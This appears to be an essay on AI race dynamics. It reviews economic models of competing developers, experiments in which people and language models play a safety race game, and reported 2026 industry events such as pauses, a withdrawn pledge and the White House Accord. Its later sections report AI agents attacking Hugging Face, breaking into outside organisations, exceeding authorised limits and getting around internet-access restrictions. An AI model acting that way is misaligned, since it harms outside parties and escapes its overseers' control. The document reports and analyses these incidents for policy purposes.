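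This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while spending billions of dollars to build more powerful models. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, another co-author, says that companies may support regulation because common rules would reduce the pressure on them to sacrifice safety. Amodei's critics suspected him of wanting rules that would hurt his rivals, but a company in this position could want rules that also restrict itself, purely out of self-interest. The explanation doesn't show that the companies are sincere, since one that thought the risk was small and the publicity useful might behave the same way.

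The model also implies that limiting computing power could make a race among many companies safer but a race between two more dangerous. More resources for each company always bring AGI sooner. When there are few companies, extra resources can also reduce the risk, because each company can do more safety work without falling behind. Above the critical number of companies, extra resources increase the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see a possible role for mergers and for a cautious public project, which could lead private companies to be more careful too.

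They also find that a company can sometimes help itself by committing to go slower, if its rivals believe it, because they then have less reason to hurry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about what one company can achieve. In his main example, its rivals also slow down, but only part of the way, so most of the benefit requires a rule that covers everyone.

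### Do more competitors always make it worse?

Polborn, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that two could be the worst number, and that adding more would make competitors less reckless.

The difference comes from when a competitor's cut in safety increases its own risk. In the 2013 model, a team's recklessness matters only if it wins, so a team in a large field can cut safety with little added risk to itself. In Polborn's model, every competitor has a product, and the least safe product determines the chance of catastrophe, so a competitor that cuts safety further than the rest increases its own risk whether or not it wins. The gain from cutting further is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of competitors. This falls from 0.25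 with two competitors to 0.16 with five, because a small advantage over four rivals is less likely to win the prize than the same advantage over one.

By his formula, two competitors is the worst number if they value the prize less than avoiding a catastrophe. If they value the prize more, three can be worse than two. Either way, two is much worse than one, because a single developer has nobody to beat and can choose whatever level of risk it prefers.

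AI development probably has some of both features. A company can cause a catastrophe without winning, as in Polborn's model, but each additional company also brings its own laboratories, staff and chances of a mistake. Polborn's model leaves out this added danger, so in it five equally reckless competitors are no more dangerous than two. Gan finds that if each company brings a fixed danger of its own, companies may put less of their computing power into capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated. So a crowded field could be more dangerous overall even if Polborn is right that it makes each company more careful.

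Polborn also let competitors differ in how much they want to win, which the 2013 model does not. In his equilibria they are all equally reckless, and the one that most wants to win sets the limit on how reckless they can be. Once one competitor has raised the risk for everybody, the others gain nothing by taking more precautions than it does. If a small advantage is almost certain to decide the race, they all abandon all precautions, even if the prize is worth very little to them compared with survival. A race among four cautious companies and one reckless one could therefore be about as dangerous as a race among five reckless ones.

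Gan makes the most detailed attempt to measure how competition affects speed. He considers three companies in the period between the first AI that can automate the programming in AI research and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint interests would extend it to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%. If they kept racing but each had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, the risk would still be 54%. In this example, the lost time raises the risk much more than the small safety budget does, and the 2013 model cannot represent the lost time.

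These figures are illustrative. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing companies would devote half their computing power to making AI more capable, then adjusted how strongly speed affects the chance of winning until that was their best choice. His finding that the prize accounts for most of the haste therefore depends on companies racing that hard. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no adjustment could make devoting half their computing power the best choice.

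## When competitors can slow down together

Most of the models so far let each competitor choose only once. If companies can repeatedly observe and respond to each other, one that speeds up must expect its rivals to speed up too, which could make racing less attractive. But this helps only if rivals still have time to respond, and one of the most pessimistic recent models assumes that they don't.

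### A disaster that drops out of the calculation

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals, such as the United States and China, that are both close to deploying AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader and pays a cost *I*. The AI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the leader gets a prize *V* and the follower gets nothing. If it isn't, both suffer a loss *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

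- leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so it doesn't affect a rival's choice between leading and following. Leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

For example, suppose the AI has a 70% chance of being safe, the prize is 40 and the cost of deploying is 7.

| Size of the disaster (*D*) | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading |
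|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9 | −30 | 21 |
| 1,000 | −279 | −300 | 21 |

Both rivals would be better off if nobody deployed and each got zero, but each prefers leading to following. Tan calls this the "suicide region", where rivals deploy an AI even though they expect a loss. A larger disaster makes the region larger. In this example, a prize of 10 is enough to make a rival deploy, but the prize would have to be about 53 to justify the risk if *D* is 100, and about 439 if *D* is 1,000.

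Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so attacking becomes less attractive as war becomes more destructive. In the AGI race he describes, a country that waits is no safer, because its rival deploys AGI instead.

That assumption produces the whole result. Suppose instead that if one side waits, its rival deploys with probability *p* and otherwise waits too. Waiting then has an expected payoff of −*p*(1 − π)*D*. If *D* is 100, waiting is better than leading when *p* is below 30%. If *D* is 1,000, it is better when *p* is below 93%. The larger disaster now deters strongly, since even an 8% chance that the rival will hold back is enough to make waiting worthwhile. (This ignores what either side might do later.)

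Tan defends his assumption for the last stage of a race already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled the choice before a race begins, and Tan acknowledges their finding that cooperation can be stable if the harm from the disaster would outweigh the benefit of coming first.

His model also assumes that both sides are equally careful. If a developer thinks its rival's AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its own has a 70% chance, the advantage of leading rises from 21 to 31 when *D* is 100, and to 121 when *D* is 1,000. The people most worried about a disaster may therefore have the strongest reason to race, if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan thinks the heads of several AI companies have reasoned this way.

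Tan suggests two remedies. Developers could deposit money that they would lose if they deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to make the leader take full account of both sides' losses, and Tan admits that this is impossible for a disaster that kills everyone. The rivals could also agree to share the prize. With *D* at 100, the follower would have to get about 45% of the prize for the leader to wait as long as the two sides would jointly want. A country that expected to dominate the world would be giving up a lot, and the loser would have to trust the winner to share the prize.

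### Two companies that can change their speed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh assume nearly the opposite. Their two companies compete indefinitely, and neither can win outright. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as it can go), and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

There is no risk as long as neither company's capability is ahead of safety. Once the more advanced company's capability gets ahead of safety, the hazard rate becomes positive, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. Companies level with safety can therefore avoid all risk by advancing together at speed *g*, which is what pacing means in this model.

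A company's profits grow at a rate α when it advances at full speed, and shrink at a rate β when its rival does. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they face no risk. Racing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth and a hazard rate λ to the danger. When the hazard is constant, pacing is better for the pair if

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Suppose *g* is 0.5, α is 0.10 and β is 0.04 a year. Racing then gives growth of 6% a year and pacing gives 3%, so pacing is better for both once the hazard exceeds 3% a year.

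Fudenberg and Koh find a second cutoff at (1 − *g*)α, which is 5% a year in this example. The two cutoffs divide hazard rates into three regions, and the table shows one rate from each. Future profits are discounted at 10% a year and given as a multiple of a company's current annual profit.

| Hazard rate when racing | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 16.7 | 14.3 | Racing only |
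| 4% a year | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% a year | 10.0 | 14.3 | Pacing only |

When the hazard is 2% a year, a company can get at least 16.7 by racing, whatever its rival does, so no promise to pace would last. But the companies in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. The rest of the world might well find that hazard intolerable, since it means an 18% chance of disaster within ten years. Somebody would then have to impose a slowdown, because the companies have no reason to agree to one.

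### Why wanting to slow down is not enough

At a hazard of 4%, each company would be 14% better off if both paced, but racing is still an equilibrium. If the two are level and only one slows down, its rival becomes the more advanced company and is still ahead of safety, so the hazard remains 4%. The slower company gives up 5 percentage points of growth a year without reducing the hazard.

A company that is ahead of its rival can do a little better by slowing to the speed of safety research, which removes the 4% annual hazard until the rival catches up. But it still gives up 5 points of growth. Slowing down against a rival that never will is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 5% a year, so racing stops being an equilibrium above that level.

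The cutoff is lower for the pair because, when both companies slow down, each company's profits also suffer less from the other's progress. This benefit is worth 2 points a year here, and a company that slows down alone doesn't get it.

Pacing works because of how each company expects the other to respond. Each can pace for as long as the other does, and race forever if either speeds up. In the middle region, a company that speeds up under this strategy gets 12.5 instead of 14.3. The threat to race forever is believable because once racing has started, neither company wants to be the only one to stop. So the companies can slow down without new incentives if each has a good reason to believe that the other will too.

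Some AI executives seem to think they are in this position. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined, and replied "I think so". Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

It may also be too late to pace if the companies are already far ahead of safety. They would have to pause until it caught up, losing growth while the existing models remained dangerous. In the example with a 4% hazard, two evenly matched companies would accept a pause of up to about two years, enough for safety to catch up with one year of full-speed progress. If they were further ahead of safety, both would prefer to keep racing, even if they trusted each other completely. At a 6% hazard, they would accept a pause of up to nearly five years.

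Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 3% and 5% to 1.2% and 2%, because companies gain less by moving faster than safety research. If rivalry intensifies instead, with β rising from 0.04 to 0.09, the lower cutoff falls from 3% to 0.5% while the upper one stays at 5%. Racing together then brings the companies almost no growth, so they can sustain pacing at a much lower hazard, but they can still get stuck in a race at any hazard up to 5%.

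All this works only if a company that falls behind can respond by racing. If one advance would give its owner permanent control, a threat to race afterwards is worthless, and the situation looks much more like Tan's. The best time to agree on pacing is therefore well before anyone expects such an advance.

### What rivals should know about each other

Public information about capabilities can make the race in the 2013 model more dangerous, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model hidden capabilities cause the problems. These results are compatible because information has a different role in each model.

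When each company moves only once, knowing that a rival is close tempts a company to cut safety, and the rival can't respond. When companies can keep adjusting their speed, they can also use information about each other to check whether both are keeping to the agreed pace. A company that expects its rival to notice cheating has less to gain from cheating.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which each company's new models stay hidden for a fixed time before release. A company that secretly races during that time builds up a lead before its rival can respond. With the same profit and discount rates as before, the paper's formula gives the longest delay at which pacing still works:

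| Hazard rate when racing | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 3.1% a year | 9 months |
| 3.5% a year | 4 years |
| 4% a year | 9 years |

At 5% or more, pacing works however long the delay. The example behind these limits is slow by the standards of the AI industry. If growth, risk and discounting were all ten times as fast, the limits would be about four weeks, five months and eleven months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay, which is another argument for Amodei's first step.

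In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can't start again. Suppose each company can see immediately when the other stops. Eventually the technology becomes so dangerous that a company would rather stop than go further, even if its rival has already stopped. If either company stops at that point, the other will see it and stop too.

Perfect information ends this race, but perhaps much too late, because this limit can still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, a company whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 units of development, while two competing companies could go on to about 3.5. I calculate that the chance of a disaster along the way is about 44% in the first case and 78% in the second.

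If it takes too long for a company to learn that its rival has stopped, both may keep racing until there is a disaster. The company that stops first falls behind, and still faces the danger from the race, until its rival finds out.

Faster detection is usually better, but Fudenberg and Koh find an exception when each company is only moderately confident that its rival is rational. With slow detection, a company might stop at once because waiting for its rival to stop first would be too dangerous. Somewhat faster detection makes waiting less dangerous, so each may wait for the other and neither stops. Very fast detection solves this problem because a company that stops first knows its rival will follow almost immediately. If the companies have very little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

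Tan expects monitoring to help early in a race and possibly do harm at the end. A leader that knows its rival is years behind can take time to work on safety. But a rival that learns it is about to lose might deploy its AI before it is safe. As in the 2013 model, the problem is that only one move is left and nobody can respond to it.

Inspectors might therefore do best to report whether each company is keeping to the agreed limit, without publishing how close each is to its next breakthrough. If the limit is on capability, these reports would still reveal something about what each company has. But if all the companies are at the same limit, they have less reason to panic about a rival's progress.

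### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

Gan's model of three companies can help show what an agreement would have to change. In the model, a racing company accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a rule made in the companies' joint interest, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

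The 8.3 points have three sources:

| Source of the pressure | Points per month of delay |
|---|---|
| Preferring profits sooner | 0.25 |
| Counting only a third of the danger one's own speed adds | 0.50 |
| Competing for the commercial prize | 7.5 |

By this measure, the prize accounts for about nine-tenths of the pressure. Its effect on the chance of catastrophe is harder to isolate because the causes strengthen each other. For example, a company that counts only a third of the danger it adds responds three times as strongly to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

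Removing the competition for the prize reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, and then making each company count all the danger it adds reduces it to 6%. In that order, removing the competition accounts for 91% of the total reduction. If the companies first count all the danger they add, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the competition then accounts for only 39%. The two shares average 65%. If the risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

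Without competition for the prize, the companies would devote 0.33% of their computing power to making AI more capable, compared with the 50% that Gan assumes when they race. If they still competed but each counted all the danger it added, they would devote 3.1%. The race is fast in this model only when companies both compete for the prize and don't count all the danger they add, so a policy that addressed either problem could help a great deal.

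If only one of the three companies slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two cut the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

Gan finds that complete openness could replace a common rule. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and the danger from each company's research would affect its own models as much as anyone else's. They would then slow down voluntarily. But real companies publish late and keep a lot secret, and foreign competitors could also use what they published. I doubt a company would give up its most valuable secrets unless a law required it to.

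### What this implies for the White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026 asks companies to adopt safety controls and audits but sets no limit on how fast they may develop AI. In Gan's model, it doesn't slow the race because every company gains as much from speed as before.

The audits could still make AI safer by persuading companies to spend more on safety. But when every company spends 25% of its computing power on safety, the risk remains high, at 54%, partly because the companies put the remaining 75% into capability research, up from 50%. With the same safety spending, a common rule would reduce the risk to about 4%.

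Making safety research more productive has a similar result. If it were 25% more productive and the companies kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But safer development makes speed less risky, so the companies go faster and the risk falls only to 66%, which loses about a quarter of the benefit.

Gan doesn't try to measure how well the audits would work. They might be more useful later if the companies or the government agreed on a speed limit, because auditors who already knew how a company trained its models could check whether it was complying. This would reassure rivals only if the auditors shared some of their findings, and the accord doesn't require them to make any public.

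### How long states could keep a pause

A rule for American companies would not cover Chinese companies. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that some domestic rules could raise the worldwide risk while lowering the risk from the leading country's own AI. Such rules would slow the leader most when its AI was already very powerful, giving a follower that was still racing time to catch up.

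If two countries pause, each still has to worry that the other will continue in secret. In Gan's example, the follower begins six months behind. At first it gets about four-fifths of its progress by learning from the leader, but it has less to learn as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

Data centre construction may continue during a pause in AI development. If computing power keeps doubling every six months, a country that waits longer before breaking the agreement can then advance much faster. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The leader would have to discover the cheating sooner, which requires more monitoring. In the example, this monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the time to catch up falls below 6.9 months, which happens after about 19 months.

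| Conditions | How long both countries would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 19 months |
| Both also carry out matched safety research, with verification | 25 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 32 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They would not start |

The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. None of these versions would last that long. Gan's numbers are illustrative, and he assumes what each country has to gain, but the underlying problem is real. An agreement that also limited the growth of computing power should last longer, because the speed at which a cheater could catch up would increase less over time.

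The danger also depends on how evenly matched the countries are. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Being evenly matched might make an agreement seem fairer, but would leave less time to respond to cheating.

Gan leaves out another drawback of monitoring. He cites work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who learns enough about a data centre to verify a pause may also learn how to attack it.

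### Restraint by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a different proposal on that vulnerability. It argues that major powers may soon deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI. If one state's project seemed about to make such dominance possible, others could threaten to disable it, for example with a cyberattack. A state that expected this would have less reason to race. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction, and says it is describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

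In Tan's race, a country that waits has no way to stop its rival from collecting the prize, and sabotage could provide one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies punish cheating by racing, which puts everyone in danger. Successful sabotage would stop the cheater without starting a race.

The main objection is that the threats could lead to war. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider deterrence promising but warn of military escalation. States would have strong reasons to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage. If that protection worked, only the threat of a missile strike would remain, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think would be dangerously unstable. They also doubt that deterrence could do more than slow AI down.

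A government would have to decide from outside when a rival's project had become dangerous enough to attack. If it attacked too early, it might start a war over an ordinary data centre, and if it waited too long, the rival might already be able to defend itself or strike back. Inspections would make such mistakes less likely, and an agreement could give governments ways to respond to a suspected violation before they considered an attack.

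## How people, language models and AI companies behave in races

The competitors in these models work out which choice benefits them most and make it. Real competitors may be more careful or more reckless than that, and they may hold grudges. In 2026, while AI companies were in a real race, researchers put people and language models through the same simple race.

### People in a two-player race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A safe step moved a company forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. The companies also split 4 points in proportion to their speed in that round, and a company that chose Safe lost 1 point for its precautions. Unsafe therefore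 always earned more within a round, with 2.4 points instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losing companies did not face this risk.

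The table gives a player's average earnings from three ways of playing a nine-round race, the expected length. The last column shows how often people chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe step against an always-safe rival | People's choices of Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
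| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

At the 10% level, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so there is hardly a dilemma. At the higher levels, two reckless players do much worse than two careful ones, but a single unsafe step against a careful rival still wins the whole prize at little risk. A player who always chose Safe against a rival who never did would lose and get about 5 points, which is not much better than a setback, so enmity, in the terms of the 2013 model, is close to 1.

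Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would take more care at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, also did not predict how they played.

The rival's last move did predict whether a player chose Unsafe. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of doing so were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on companies responding to each other in this way, but such responses can also keep a race going once somebody has started it.

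The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In the most favourable version of the analysis, each step of lead reduces a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, and the result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). If the analysis ignores what the player did in the first round, the result is not significant (*p* = 0.113). The result also applies only to play after both players had chosen Safe. After a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, if anything. The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again on new players.

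The higher rate of unsafe play at 10% is also doubtful. The researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group at 60%. The gap in unsafe play is no longer clear once the analysis controls for differences like these.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about AI is that a disaster hurt only the winner's own earnings, whereas in the 2013 model it harms everyone. People might take more care if their choices could hurt strangers, but they might also take less, because letting a rival win would no longer protect them. Everyone in the experiment also had a rival, so it can't show how much more careful people would have been without one.

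### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human figure of 56%, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

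People and models differed more in their sequences of moves than in their averages. The researchers grouped the records of play by sequence and found eleven common patterns. The human records included all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 record fitted one of two. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average, but more than half of its records fitted none of the patterns.

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. As the table above shows, this is roughly how two identical players should choose, and people chose very differently. The choices of two Gemini models also depended mainly on the maximum risk, while GPT-5-nano's depended mainly on its position in the race. Claude Sonnet 5, like people, responded mostly to the rival's last move.

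The models' behavior also depended heavily on their instructions. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models they tested this way. These results therefore reflect the instructions as well as the model, and a company using a model to plan its strategy could get almost any level of caution it asked for.

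It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and his co-authors tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The larger models probably do better, but without the same test, nobody can tell whether they were being reckless or had misjudged the score.

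The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as players were added. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these results are weak evidence about whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous.

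### Acting out a race between states and companies

A role-playing game called Intelligence Rising is less controlled but much closer to real politics. Four teams usually play two states and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose their actions without seeing the others' choices, and they can keep some actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and a dice roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

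*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. When research was public, the simulated companies almost always raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in private. They usually slowed down only when a government stepped in, and even then some cheated. In one example, a company signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret.

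The states behaved much as Gubrud had feared they would with nanotechnology. Races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Negotiations left until the last moment usually failed. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on strict verification.

These games also cast some doubt on Gan's idea that complete openness could replace a speed limit. Companies whose research was public still competed for researchers and tried to be first to the next advance.

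However, the game is partly designed to produce these results. Players have victory conditions, and its designers arranged for companies to race ahead unless governments act early. Three of the four authors helped create the game, ran the sessions and interpreted them. Only 17 of the 43 sessions have written records. Many players already worked on AI risk or were training to, and no real money or lives were at stake. We can use the games to see how an agreement might fail, but not to estimate how often real agreements would.

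### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

AI companies have far more at stake than these players, and in 2026 they left a mixed record.

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) and *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, 2026) reported the change.

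This is the year's clearest case of rivalry reducing safety. In the 2013 model, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and Anthropic wrote a similar rule into its policy. But the evidence concerns a promise, and does not show that the company went on to train a model it would otherwise have delayed. Anthropic could also argue that pausing alone might only put a less careful company in front, which may be true, though any company in a race could make the same argument.

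In June Anthropic proposed a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing AI. It said the leading companies would all have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine. But the proposal fits the February change quite well, since a company can be willing to slow down only if its rivals do too.

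### The letter and the summer pauses

More than 1,100 people signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", most of them staff at the leading companies. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, the signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the letter states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours.

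The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry would like to go slower if their rivals had to as well, though signing it slowed nothing down by itself. Models of racing companies predict this preference. Some of the signatures were probably also a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents about two weeks earlier.

OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their training. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that for two weeks it had paused the training that prepares its models for release, and that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

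Some people in the industry credited the letter, according to Fortune. One of them was Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who added, "Next time let’s do it proactively". His second remark, which implies that the pauses were reactive, is better supported. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that the July attack forced the company to pause. A company that has lost control of its own agents needs to stop and find out why, whatever its rivals are doing, so the summer pauses are little evidence of how either company would behave without an incident.

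Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins by their models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and Meta blamed a badly configured test. People testing something new can make that sort of mistake even when they aren't in a hurry, so the incidents don't prove that racing made anyone careless.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. A few days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access.

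The shelved release is better evidence of restraint despite rivalry. OpenAI found the fault in its own tests, before any customer had the model, and it gave up a planned product in the same week that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5. But it already had a competitive model, GPT-6 Astra, on the market. Customers don't want a model that ignores its limits, and one that did serious damage could bring ruinous lawsuits. Politicians were also watching the company closely after the summer. OpenAI showed only that it would give up a little ground to its rivals for safety.

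### What the companies and governments agreed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and said he would appoint somebody to oversee it, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company could sign without slowing down or giving up any sales, so signing is little evidence of either rivalry or restraint. The amount of access the companies give their auditors will be better evidence.

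The United States and China had announced a new dialogue four days earlier. They agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold further talks, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could be valuable if a runaway AI system in one country looked like an attack to the other. Neither government promised to slow its AI development, and Trump was still refusing to do so. The dialogue shows that rivals can talk during a race, as the superpowers did during the Cold War.

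OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating to test each other's models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems*. The deal would cover only models already on sale. Rivals can easily cooperate on those, because a competitor can buy access to them anyway. Unreleased models matter more for a race, and the companies have much stronger reasons to hide them.

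### Anthropic's six-week delay

AI companies kept releasing new products after the talk of slowing down in September. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists a cheaper Claude model, a new ChatGPT interface and a Google workplace agent, all from 7 and 8 October. None of these breaks a promise to pace frontier development, since a cheap model can be much less capable than the best one.

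Anthropic had called for a slowdown more loudly than any other AI company, but its own progress was speeding up. It let researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data and interview staff for a report. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason.

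On 30 November, a few weeks after that report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, when a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, and it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others.

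Amodei's six-week pause in pretraining is the best evidence from 2026 of restraint despite rivalry. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he writes that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. He also paused without an agreement binding anyone else, although his own company had said in February that it would not promise to do so.

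The delay is small compared with the speed of development. At twice the previous year's pace, a year with a six-week stop would still produce as much progress as about 21 months at the old pace. In the earlier example, where a year of research removes a tenth of a 30% risk, six extra weeks lower the risk by about 0.4 percentage points. If research removed a third of the risk each year, the same six weeks would lower it by 1.4 points. Moving so many people to safety work may well matter more than the delay. Smaller experiments continued during the stop, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so Anthropic will make up some of the lost time.

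Anthropic's motives were probably mixed. A company wants to protect its models from thieves even if the models aren't dangerous, and each new model costs more to train than the last. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese version of the same article, cites Semafor's Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slowdown would suit the companies because investors could more easily see how they would make a profit. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement. Its shares rose 16% on the day, but a broker also recommended them and they joined a major index that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay. If a delay costs a company little, though, we can infer less from it about what the company would do when a delay was expensive.

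OpenAI answered within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety methods improved. A company would have to show that it had reliable safeguards for one level before moving to the next. Amodei had asked Congress for a more specific rule that would bar a much stronger new model from helping to build its successor for the first 60 to 90 days and let a regulator extend the wait.

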